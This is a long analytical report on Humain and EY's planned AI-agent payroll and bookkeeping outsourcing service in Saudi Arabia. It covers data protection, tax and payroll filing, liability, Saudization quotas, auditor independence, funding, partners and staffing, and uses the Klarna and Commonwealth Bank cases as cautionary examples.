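Changes in how clients pay are harder to trace. Teleperformance is expanding its "outcome-based" business, which covers sales, debt collection and persuading customers not to cancel. This business and back-office services together make up more than 15% of revenue, but that figure combines a way of charging with a type of work, so it doesn't show how much clients pay by result. These outcomes are also easier to count than correct payslips, since a customer either pays a debt or doesn't.

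Teleperformance loses revenue whenever it automates work that a client pays for by the hour. Humain has no existing outsourcing business in Saudi Arabia to protect, so it could offer a low price per payslip from the start. But it has no record of exceptions from earlier clients on which to base that price. If it expects exceptions in 20% of payslips and they occur in 50%, the early contracts could lose money every month until they expire.

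### Two companies that brought people back

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both announced that AI had replaced customer service work and later partly reversed course. Neither case involved back-office work such as accounts or payroll, but companies could easily make the same mistakes there.

Klarna is a Swedish payments company that relied heavily on outsourcing firms for its customer service. In February 2024, it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human staff, and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2.

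In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was narrower than many headlines suggested, because Klarna kept using its chatbot for routine questions. By late 2025, the company estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff.

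Klarna's early figures may have been accurate without showing the problem. A chat may end after two minutes because the chatbot solved the customer's issue or because the customer gave up. Difficult cases are also a small share of the total, so handling them poorly hardly changes an average.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, acknowledged that it had not considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary, and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

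Both sides' numbers could be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while demand rose by 3,000, staff would have 1,000 more calls to answer each week, so the bank would still need all of them even though the bot was useful. A company that introduces AI agents to process invoices can make the same mistake if it counts the invoices the agents process and ignores how many arrive.

The bank could correct its decision within weeks because the 45 people were still there. A company that outsources its payroll would be safer keeping a few of its clerks until the service has handled at least one difficult month, such as one with annual bonuses.

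## Saudi rules on data, pay, tax, jobs and auditors

A Saudi company can pay a provider to run its payroll and bookkeeping, but it keeps nearly all the legal duties that come with them. If an agent leaks salaries or understates a tax bill, the authorities will normally pursue the client, which then has to recover the money from its provider. Saudi rules also limit where Humain can run its models and which companies EY can serve.

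### What the data law asks of a client

The Personal Data Protection Law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) classifies employers as controllers. The food distributor in the payroll example would therefore be the controller of its 1,000 employees' data. Humain would probably be a processor, and so would EY if its staff handled the records.

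The investment ministry's English text of the *Personal Data Protection Law* (MISA, 2025) requires a controller to choose only processors that provide the necessary guarantees and to monitor their compliance. Hiring a processor doesn't reduce the controller's responsibility to its employees or to the regulator, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). The distributor would also need a list of subcontractors, since an agent from Humain's marketplace could give another developer access to the distributor's payroll.

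The distributor doesn't need its employees' consent to process their data for payroll, because the law waives that requirement for processing that carries out another law or an agreement with the person concerned. Using the same data to improve Humain's agents is a different purpose. Chambers notes that the law applies whenever personal data is used to train or tune an AI system. If Humain wanted to train a model on emails about overtime, for example, it would need the distributor's permission and a separate legal basis, or would have to anonymise the emails so well that nobody could identify the senders.

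Salaries and bank account numbers are ordinary personal data under the law. Sick leave records and fingerprints from a time clock are "sensitive" data, which companies can't process on the basis of their own legitimate interests. A payroll usually contains both kinds, so it would be sensible to give the agent access only to the number of sick days, not to the medical certificate.

Controllers must also take sufficient steps to verify that data is accurate before they process it. If an agent gives a new housing allowance to the wrong Mohammed Al-Harbi, the distributor may have broken data protection law as well as issued a wrong payslip, though a single mistake might not break the law if the distributor had reasonable checks. After correcting a record, the controller must notify everyone who received the old version, such as the bank.

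If a leak of personal data could harm people, the controller must notify SDAIA within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If Humain discovered a leak on Sunday and told the distributor on Wednesday, the distributor could argue that its 72 hours started on Wednesday, but SDAIA might well ask why the distributor's monitoring had missed the leak. A contract requiring the provider to report leaks within a few hours would avoid most of this argument.

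SDAIA enforces these duties. Its committees issued 48 decisions confirming violations in about a year, according to Chambers. In June 2026, it fined or warned organisations for offences that included failing to report leaks within 72 hours, as Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* reported. The maximum fine is 5 million riyals, or 10 million for a repeat offence. Employees can also claim compensation in court, but Saudi Arabia has no class actions for privacy violations. Each employee would have to bring a separate claim, so for now a client has more reason to worry about SDAIA than about lawsuits.

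### When payroll data may leave the Kingdom

The law doesn't generally require companies to store personal data in Saudi Arabia, but it sets conditions for transferring data abroad. Transfers include remote access, so payroll data stored in Riyadh can legally count as transferred when someone opens it from another country.

| Arrangement | Transfer abroad? |
|---|---|
| Database, model and reviewers all in Saudi Arabia | No |
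| Database in Riyadh, reviewer in Cairo opens a payslip | Yes |
| Database in Riyadh, agent sends an employee's email to a model hosted abroad | Yes |
| Database and model on AWS outside the Kingdom | Yes |

A transfer must serve a permitted purpose, such as carrying out an obligation to which the employee is a party. It must not harm national security and must include as little data as possible. The destination must protect the data at least as well as Saudi law does. SDAIA is supposed to publish a list of countries that meet this standard but had not done so by March 2026.

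Without a list, companies have to rely on exemptions. King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers Under Saudi Arabia's Data Protection Law* explains that companies can transfer data in certain exempt cases if they carry out a risk assessment and use an approved safeguard. One safeguard is a set of contract terms written by SDAIA, the *Standard Contractual Clauses for Personal Data Transfer* (2025). The exempt cases include central operations within a multinational group and services to the people whose data is transferred. Payroll for an unrelated Saudi company doesn't fit the first case. It might fit the second, since the employees receive the payslips, but a client would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on that.

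This gives Humain an advantage when it runs its models in Dammam. A Saudi client could avoid the transfer rules if the reviewers and technical support staff were in the Kingdom too. If the service used a model on AWS abroad, or reviewers at EY's hubs in Egypt and Bahrain, the client would need a safeguard for each route. Replacing names with staff numbers would expose less data, but the rules would still apply because anyone with the staff list could match the numbers to names.

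Some clients face stricter rules, because the central bank regulates outsourcing by financial institutions and separate rules cover government data and cloud services. Chambers reports that organisations generally follow the strictest rule that applies to them. A bank might therefore have to keep its payroll in the Kingdom when a food distributor would not.

The rules may soon change. On 6 October 2026, SDAIA opened a consultation on amendments to the law's implementing regulation that would clarify the provisions on storing personal data, according to Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026). A client signing a five-year contract should make sure it can require Humain to move its data if the final rules make that necessary.

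SDAIA also offers a way to test a new service before selling it widely. In October 2026, it opened a two-month registration period for private organisations that want to test, under its direct supervision, products that use personal data (Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تفتح التسجيل لمسار حماية البيانات الشخصية*). A successful trial would give clients evidence about data protection that doesn't come from Humain or EY, though it wouldn't show whether the payslips were right.

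### What an agent would have to file

A provider that runs both payroll and finance has to meet several deadlines, some monthly and one for every invoice.

| Duty | Authority | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wage report | Labour ministry, through Mudad | Within 30 days of the date wages are due |
| Social insurance | General Organization for Social Insurance | 15th of the following month |
| Electronic invoice to a business | Zakat, Tax and Customs Authority (ZATCA) | Before the buyer receives it |
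| Electronic invoice to a consumer | ZATCA | Within 24 hours |
| Value added tax (VAT) return | ZATCA | End of the month after the tax period |
| Zakat return | ZATCA | Within 120 days of the end of the financial year |

The deadlines are easy to program. The harder part is getting the right figures into each report.

The labour law sets overtime pay at the hourly wage plus half of the hourly basic wage. In the payroll example, the warehouse supervisor got 37.50 riyals an hour, one and a half times his basic hourly pay of 25 riyals. But the law's definition of "wage" includes regular allowances. With these, he earns 8,100 riyals a month for 240 hours, or 33.75 riyals an hour, and adding half of 25 gives an overtime rate of 46.25. He would be owed another 87.50 riyals for his ten hours of overtime. If 200 colleagues had the same pay and overtime, the monthly shortfall would be 17,500 riyals.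 Comparing the payroll with last month's wouldn't reveal the mistake, because last month's had it too.

The agent can't calculate social insurance from a timesheet alone. It also needs to know the employee's nationality and when he first joined the system, which may have been at another employer. Saudis who joined before July 2024 normally pay 9.75% of their basic salary and housing allowance. A reform set higher rates for those who joined later, rising each July until 2028, and a new entrant pays 10.75% in November 2026. Most foreign employees pay nothing, while their employer pays 2% for workplace injury insurance. On the supervisor's 7,500 riyals of salary and housing, the deduction could be about 731 riyals, 806 riyals or zero.

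Electronic invoicing suits software better. Since January 2023, ZATCA has been connecting companies to its invoicing system in stages, starting with the largest. When one business invoices another, its software first sends the invoice to ZATCA, which checks the format and required details before the seller passes it on to the buyer. The check immediately catches a missing tax number, but it can't detect that the invoiced goods were never shipped. The seller can't delete an invoice that ZATCA has cleared and has to issue a credit note instead, so if an agent sends the same bad invoice to 300 customers, the seller has to issue 300 credit notes.

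VAT requires more judgement. The rate has been 15% since July 2020. A company can usually reclaim the VAT it pays on purchases, but not on some expenses, including most restaurant meals and entertainment. If an agent records a restaurant bill of 115,000 riyals as an ordinary business purchase, it wrongly reclaims 15,000 riyals. The VAT law allows a fine of half the underpaid amount, which here would be 7,500 riyals. Large companies file every month, so the agent could repeat the mistake several times before the annual audit.

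Zakat is probably the worst candidate for automation. Companies pay roughly 2.5% of a base calculated from their capital, profits, debts and assets, and foreign owners' share of the profit is generally subject to income tax instead. Automating the return saves little time because a company files only once a year, and deciding whether one loan belongs in the base can change the bill by millions of riyals. An agent could gather the documents and draft the return for a specialist.

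### Who pays for a wrong filing

The client is the employer and the taxpayer, so it owes any missing wages and tax even if the provider made the mistake. In the restaurant example, the client has to repay the 15,000 riyals, but it was never entitled to that money. Its real loss is the 7,500-riyal fine and the cost of correcting the tax return. A contract should state whether the provider covers both.

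Overpaid wages are harder to recover. The labour law allows deductions without an employee's written consent only in limited cases, so a client may be unable to take an overpayment out of next month's salaries without each employee's consent.

Saudi Arabia's Civil Transactions Law, in force since December 2023, lets companies limit their liability to each other for breaking a contract, except for fraud or gross negligence. A provider could cap its liability at one year's fees, for example. The cap would apply to an ordinary mistake by an agent. It might not apply if the provider had let agents send payments for months without checking any of them, but a court would have to decide whether that was gross negligence.

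Saudi rules on AI don't clearly change any of this. The Kingdom has no general AI statute, according to Chambers. SDAIA holds that an AI system's developer and operator, not the system itself, are legally responsible for harm, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026) reports. But it is unclear who counts as the operator of an agent that runs on Humain's platform, follows rules configured by EY, and pays wages after the client's finance director approves them. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Law in Saudi Arabia* describes liability as one of the most complicated issues in AI regulation and says that traditional legal principles offer guidance for now.

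SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework gives public and private organisations a common method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates it to April 2026, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports its official launch in July. The framework is guidance rather than law, but a court or regulator could still use it to judge whether a provider had been careful. After a serious payroll error, Humain and EY would be in a better position if they could show that they had assessed that risk beforehand and chosen checks to reduce it.

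Other rules are still in draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists several from 2026, including cybersecurity guidelines for AI. These cover agents, their data and their APIs, so they could affect how a payroll provider guards against bank account fraud. Consultation on the guidelines closed on 5 August. A draft "AI-First Policy" would make AI the default for public services while encouraging human oversight. It could bring Humain and EY government clients, but it wouldn't make anyone else responsible for those clients' errors.

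### Jobs for Saudis

Saudi Arabia requires private companies to employ a minimum share of Saudis. Under the Nitaqat programme, the labour ministry sets each company's quota according to its size and line of business. Companies that miss their quota lose access to services such as new work visas.

Accountants have a separate quota. In 2021, the ministry required companies with at least five accountants to fill 30% of those jobs with Saudis. It raised the share to 40% in October 2025 and planned to raise it in steps to 70%. An accountant with a bachelor's degree must earn at least 6,000 riyals a month to count toward the quota. The ministry also reserves some office jobs entirely for Saudis, including personnel clerk and attendance clerk. These clerks do much of the work that a payroll agent would take over.

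These quotas are percentages, so they don't protect the number of jobs. A company with 20 accountants must employ eight Saudis at a quota of 40%. If AI agents reduce the team to ten, the company needs only four. If it outsources most of its accounting and keeps four accountants, the accounting quota no longer applies. The provider has its own quotas, but AI agents aren't employees and don't count towards them.

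The ministry expected the 2021 accounting quota to create more than 9,800 jobs for Saudis. This forecast gives a rough idea of how many jobs depend on the policy, but it covers accountants of all levels, not only those doing routine work. Unemployment among Saudis was 6.3% in early 2025, about half its 2018 level, according to the official statistics authority. Neither figure shows how many Saudis currently process payrolls and invoices, which is needed to estimate the new service's effect.

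Supporters can argue that the service would bring work to Saudi Arabia. Companies send office work abroad mainly because wages are lower there. If AI agents do most of the work, wages matter less, and companies have more reason to keep the remaining staff close to the client, which also avoids the rules on data transfers. PwC argues for moving local staff from routine transactions to "control points" such as supervising models and managing data. In its preferred model, Saudis and other Gulf nationals would handle governance and oversight, while staff from the wider region would add capacity, so a good part of the work would still be done outside the Kingdom.

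Critics can answer that the service would remove the junior jobs the quotas were meant to fill. Which side is right depends largely on where the work is done today. Suppose a service replaces 50 clerks with AI agents and ten Saudi reviewers in Riyadh. If the clerks worked abroad, Saudi Arabia gains ten jobs. If they worked in Riyadh and 20 of them were Saudi, Saudis hold ten fewer jobs and foreign residents 30 fewer. Small and medium-sized companies that have always run their payroll in-house are more likely to fit the second case.

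Training is also a problem for PwC's model. Reviewers need to recognise a wrong payslip, and accountants usually learn to do that by preparing hundreds of payslips. In their accounting study, Choi and Xie found that experienced staff were better at intervening when the software's confidence was low. If providers stop hiring beginners, they may have too few good reviewers in ten years. A provider could partly avoid this by having trainees run some payrolls by hand and compare their results with the agent's, but that costs money a competitor could save by not doing it.

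The ministry could also change the quotas, for example by counting outsourced work towards a client's quota or requiring providers to employ a certain number of Saudis for each contract. Either change would make the service more expensive, so a provider that expects to save money mainly by employing fewer people is taking a political risk as well as a technical one.

### When EY is also the auditor

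An auditor gives shareholders and lenders an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts are right. If EY prepared part of those accounts, its auditors would be checking their own firm's work and might be reluctant to report its mistakes. Accountants call this a self-review threat.

The main rules for auditors come from the international ethics code for accountants, which the Saudi accounting body SOCPA has adopted. The code applies to the whole EY network, so EY can't avoid the rules by having a different EY firm do the bookkeeping. It is strictest for public interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers.

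| Client | What EY could do |
|---|---|
| Public interest entity that EY audits | Generally no bookkeeping or payroll that feeds into the accounts |
| Private company that EY audits | Routine work only, with safeguards and with the client making the decisions |
| Company that EY does not audit | The full service, though this could prevent EY from becoming its auditor |

The code gives payroll as an example of routine work. An audit firm may calculate a private client's payroll from data the client supplies, as long as the client approves and pays it. If the food distributor were such a client, EY could calculate the supervisor's pay from approved timesheets, but it couldn't decide how to treat his disputed day off or have authority over the company's bank account.

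Under the code, whether automated work counts as routine depends partly on how the technology works and whether it relies on the audit firm's own expertise or judgement. Software that multiplies hours by an hourly rate would probably count as routine, but an agent that interprets emails, chooses between two overtime rules and settles most exceptions alone probably wouldn't. The automation that makes the service "AI-native" therefore shrinks its market, because the more of a process the agents take over, the harder it becomes for EY to offer the service to companies it audits.

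Letting Humain sign the contract wouldn't necessarily exempt EY from the rules. If EY designed the client's payroll process or resold software that runs it, its auditors could still be reviewing EY's own work. A much smaller role, such as giving Humain general advice unrelated to any particular client, would be easier to defend.

The number of affected companies could be large. EY has more than 10,000 audit engagements across 14 countries in the Middle East and North Africa (EY, 2026). This figure doesn't show how many clients would be excluded, because many of the audits are outside Saudi Arabia and one corporate group can need several. But EY probably audits many of the companies it knows best and could most easily sell the service to.

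EY could give up an audit to win an outsourcing client, but this would often be a bad trade. With a 20% share of the revenue, EY would earn 288,000 riyals a year from the payroll client in the pricing example, while the audit of a large company can easily bring in more. EY would do better to keep the audit and leave the payroll to a competitor or to Humain alone.

The code also bars an audit firm from having a close business relationship with a company it audits unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest is immaterial. Its examples include combining the two companies' products or services and marketing them together. Humain and EY say they will do something very similar, so EY almost certainly couldn't audit Humain while jointly selling the service. If Humain is only paying EY for advice, the rules on business ties matter less, but EY would still have to check whether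 the advice affected Humain's accounts.

The same restriction could extend to Humain's owners.

- **PIF** controls Humain, and the code treats a company that an audit client controls as part of that client. An audit firm for PIF would therefore have the same problem as an audit firm for Humain.
- **Aramco** owns 49%, which gives it influence over Humain but not control. Because Aramco is listed, the code would count Humain as a related company only if the stake were material to Aramco. It probably isn't, given Aramco's size. PwC audited Aramco's accounts for 2024, so the question would become practical for EY only if it took over that audit.

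EY's announcement of the plan is some evidence that it audits neither Humain nor PIF, because large audit networks normally check for such conflicts first. Humain may sell shares, and the prospectus would be better evidence because it has to name the company's auditor.

Signing up for the service could limit a client's choice of auditor if it later wants to list its shares. A prospectus normally includes several years of audited accounts, and the auditor must be independent for the whole period they cover. If a family business lets EY run its bookkeeping in 2027 and wants to list in 2029, EY may be unable to audit its accounts, leaving it three of the Big Four to choose from.

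## Who would fund, sell and staff the service

Humain can probably afford to start an outsourcing service, because staff and office software cost little compared with the data centres it is building. Finding clients may be harder, partly because Humain has also agreed with McKinsey, Accenture and Microsoft to sell AI for much of the same office work.

### Money from Aramco and others

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, and PIF kept control with the remaining 51%. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain rather than to PIF, so Humain can spend it on new projects.

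Based on the cash alone, Humain would be worth about $5.3 billion (2.6 ÷ 0.49). The figure is presumably higher because Aramco's other assets count too, but the owners' joint statement doesn't give their value. The Saudi state controls both owners, so the price is a poor guide to what an independent investor would pay.

Humain is also looking for money elsewhere.

| Source | Amount | Purpose | Status |
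|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion in 2026, plus assets | Humain's general growth | Deal completed |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $1.2 billion | Up to 250 megawatts of data centres | Non-binding agreement |
| Financing package, with Goldman Sachs advising | At least $5.33 billion | Data centres and AI chips | In preparation in May 2026 |
| New investment fund | $2.5 billion at first | Data centres | Planned |
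| Public share sale | Not announced | Not announced | Aim is to list by 2029 |

Arab News, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes the Goldman Sachs package and the new fund. The state's National Infrastructure Fund has only a non-binding agreement, so it is less firmly committed than the headline of Trends MENA's *Saudi’s Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* suggests. Such agreements can still lead to funding, and Aramco's purchase also began with a non-binding document in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026).

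Most of the money Humain is trying to raise is for data centres, which cost far more than an outsourcing service would. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) puts Humain's contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems at more than 8.76 billion riyals for 250 megawatts, or about 35 million riyals per megawatt. The price of one megawatt would pay nearly 200 outsourcing staff 15,000 riyals a month for a year.

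The service's income would also be small by comparison. At 60 riyals per payslip, as in the first pricing example, payroll for a million people would bring in 720 million riyals a year, about a twelfth of the value of that one contract. The service can't pay for the data centres, so managers busy financing them could easily neglect it. Its advantages are that clients pay every month and it needs almost no construction.

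Humain's revenue is the main unknown in its finances. Neither Arab News' history of the company's first 16 months nor *Fortune*'s reports on its funding plans include a figure. In October 2025, Amin said that Humain's chatbot had reached 300,000 active users, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI firm Humain targets dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE* (2025). That number doesn't show how many users paid, or whether any company paid for agents.

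### Why Humain wants outside investors

*Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), published in *Fortune*, links Humain's search for outside money to tighter state spending. PIF has told the companies it owns to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the planned share sale was "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one".

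PIF has reasons to be careful with money. It faces a cash squeeze and falling returns, according to *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026). In August 2025, it disclosed an $8 billion writedown on its largest construction projects (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund*).

Outside investors might also help Humain get American chips. The United Arab Emirates has an export status that lets its AI company G42 buy advanced chips without a US licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia has no such status, but Mohammed Soliman of the consulting firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors would prepare Humain for a similar arrangement. Access to these chips matters for training large models, but much less for payroll, where an agent may have to read only a few hundred messages per client each month.

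Hancock treats the attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres as an obstacle to attracting customers and investors. In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and expected a long recovery.

A Saudi payroll client can't rely on the same solution, because moving salary records to another country after an attack would count as a transfer under the data protection law. A client that wants its data to stay in the Kingdom should ask for a second site there and for proof that Humain has practised switching to it. A three-day outage late in the month, such as on the 26th, could delay everyone's wages.

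The war between the US and Iran has also made it harder to sell shares. Several Saudi companies have withdrawn planned listings, and in June, Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting postponed one that could have raised up to $800 million. Amin wants to list Humain in both Riyadh and New York, which usually raises compliance costs. Davis adds that Humain would still be building if it listed in 2029, with most of its capital spending ahead of it.

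A share sale would help outsiders judge the outsourcing service, because Humain would have to publish audited accounts. Preparing for the sale could also give Humain a reason to sign well-known clients quickly, even at a loss, and to announce contracts before the agents have run a full year of payrolls.

### Who might sign first

Humain has customers and prospective customers, but the known agreements are for technology.

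| Customer | What it would get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Humain One | Agreed in March 2026 |
| Cohere, a Canadian AI developer | At least 50 megawatts of computing capacity | Agreed |
| Aramco | AI infrastructure and services | Expected |
| Outsourcing client | The service planned with EY | None named |

Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* describes the second agreement, which is some evidence of independent demand for Humain's data centres because Cohere is not a Saudi state company. It doesn't show that a finance director would trust Humain to handle salaries. *HUMAIN sets sights on making Saudi Arabia as global AI exporter* (Ismail, 2026) reports Amin's remark that foreign clients such as Amazon already use Saudi data centres, but that doesn't show such trust either.

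Humain's joint venture with the telecoms company stc has started to sign business clients, according to AI in Arabia's *HUMAIN's Enterprise AI Marketplace Has Its First US Customer* (2026), which is a weak source. The venture develops and operates data centres, so its clients are presumably buying computing capacity too.

Everything else about the first outsourcing clients is a guess. Companies that PIF owns seem the most likely, because PIF can introduce them to Humain and many are new enough to have few old payroll systems. However, stc, in which PIF holds a majority, already has an outsourcing subsidiary, upsource. Other PIF companies could buy from upsource instead, and stc has little reason to pay a competitor.

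Aramco is a less obvious customer than its stake suggests. The joint statement says Aramco is expected to use Humain's infrastructure for "industrial applications", which could mean predicting when a pump will fail. It doesn't mention payroll or accounts. Aramco can also spread the cost of its own payroll department over tens of thousands of employees, so it has less to gain from outsourcing than a food distributor with 1,000.

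Ministries have many employees and plenty of routine paperwork, and Humain already has an agreement with Accenture to bring AI to government bodies. But government data is subject to separate rules, and paying ministry staff late would cause a public scandal. So ministries may prefer to start with something less risky, such as answering employees' questions about leave.

### Why sales to sister companies prove less

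A contract between two companies with the same owner may reflect the owner's wishes rather than the quality of the service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company wholly owned by PIF pays Humain 75 riyals per monthly payslip for 10,000 employees, although a competitor charges 60. The company overpays by 1.8 million riyals a year. PIF gets back 51% of that through Humain, or about 0.9 million, and loses the rest to Aramco.

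That looks like a bad deal for PIF until Humain sells shares. If investors value Humain at 20 times its annual profit, an extra 1.8 million riyals of profit adds 36 million to its value, and PIF's share of that is about 18 million. There is no sign that PIF does this, but investors would have good reason to check how much of Humain's revenue comes from PIF's companies and at what prices. International accounting standards require companies to report significant dealings with related companies, though companies controlled by the same government can give less detail.

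Renewals by sister companies are also weaker evidence of demand, because a PIF company that is unhappy with its payslips may stay to avoid embarrassing its owner. A full-price renewal by an unrelated client, which can leave at the end of its contract, would be much better evidence.

Sister companies are still good places to test the service. If a PIF company with 5,000 employees published its error rate and the number of cases that people had to resolve, those figures would be just as informative as an unrelated company's. Humain could sensibly start with such clients, provided it doesn't present them as proof of market demand.

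### Other firms selling Humain's AI

EY is one of several firms that help Humain sell AI to businesses, and their work overlaps.

| Partner | What it contributes | Where it overlaps with the EY plan |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Redesigning work and building AI tools | Finance, HR and procurement |
| Accenture | Redesigning processes, connecting systems and training staff | Operating the AI after it is installed |
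| Microsoft | Its AI assistant and cloud, sold together with Humain One | Office work that clients automate themselves |

McKinsey plans to identify where a client should use AI and how the client's work should change. Its AI division, QuantumBlack, builds the tools, and Humain supplies the local infrastructure and applications. McKinsey and EY would both redesign finance and HR departments around Humain's technology. The main difference is that McKinsey's client would normally keep running the department, whereas EY and Humain want to run it for the client.

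Accenture comes closer to outsourcing. Its agreement covers "ongoing operations" as well as design, according to *HUMAIN names Accenture as Strategic Reinvention & AI Partner in Saudi market*. Omar Boulos, who heads Accenture in the Middle East and Africa, contrasted the arrangement with "traditional advisory-led models". Operating a client's AI system is different from taking responsibility for the client's payroll, but Accenture could easily add that, since it already runs finance and HR work for clients elsewhere.

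Humain and Microsoft expanded their agreement on 31 August 2026. They plan to sell Humain One together with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for programs such as Word and Excel, and aim to reach one million business users in the Middle East and Africa, according to The Datatech Times' *Microsoft and HUMAIN launch AI productivity bundle for MEA enterprises* (2026). If the bundle sells well, it could reduce demand for outsourcing, because a company that can run its payroll with a few clerks and AI agents has less reason to outsource it. It could also help the outsourcing service, because clients that already use Humain One would be easier to connect.

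The food distributor from the payroll example could therefore get different proposals depending on which firm it called. McKinsey might redesign its finance department, Accenture might install agents and keep them running, Microsoft might sell it licences, and EY might take over its payroll entirely. Humain would supply technology in every case, so it has less reason than EY to care which firm the distributor chooses. McKinsey describes its deal as part of an "open ecosystem" of alliances, and the published accounts of the EY and Accenture deals don't mention exclusivity.

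The auditor rules also give the other firms an opening. Where EY is the auditor, Humain could sell the same agents through Accenture instead.

Humain took over CNTXT in November 2026 and can sell directly to CNTXT's existing customers. According to Wamda, CNTXT also has its own software products, and staff who connect business systems, secure them and support them after installation. These skills would help with some of the harder technical parts of an outsourced payroll, such as linking AI agents to an old staff database or repairing a failed bank connection the night before payday. Neither company disclosed how ownership of CNTXT changed.

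### Who would do the work

EY has announced two new centres in the region that could in theory supply people.

In July 2026, EY MENA launched a hub in Egypt that is meant to create more than 1,000 jobs over three years, according to *EY MENA Launches Regional Consulting and Technology Hub in Egypt* (2026), a paid advertisement in Egypt Independent. The jobs would add about 12% to EY MENA's 8,500 staff. Most would be in consulting and technology, including cybersecurity, data analysis and AI, but the advertisement also lists "more business services", which could cover outsourced office work.

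The second hub is smaller and less advanced. In November 2026, EY MENA and Tamkeen, Bahrain's labour fund, signed a memorandum of understanding for a centre with 125 jobs, according to Thailand Business News' *On the Sidelines of Gateway Gulf 2026, Tamkeen Signs MoU* (2026).

Neither hub has a known link to the service with Humain. EY launched the Egyptian hub three months before it announced the outsourcing plan, and both hubs would make sense without the plan, because consulting firms commonly move work to cheaper places. The job numbers are therefore not evidence that EY is hiring payroll reviewers.

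For a rough estimate of staffing, suppose the service has 100 clients with 1,000 employees each, and each client's payroll takes 40 hours of human work a month, including exceptions, spot checks and employees' questions. At 160 hours a month per person, 25 people could do it. But if all the work falls in the week before payday, when each person has only 40 hours, the service would need 100 people. It could reduce this peak by persuading clients to pay their employees on different dates, and it could give reviewers invoices to check during the rest of the month.

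A smaller team also weakens the case for hiring abroad. If a reviewer costs 15,000 riyals a month in Riyadh and 6,000 in Cairo, moving 100 reviewers to Cairo saves 900,000 riyals a month, or 9 riyals on each of the 100,000 payslips. With 25 reviewers, the saving is only 2.25 riyals on a payslip that sells for 60. To get that saving, Humain and EY would have to comply with the rules on sending data abroad and explain to clients why someone in another country can see their employees' salaries.
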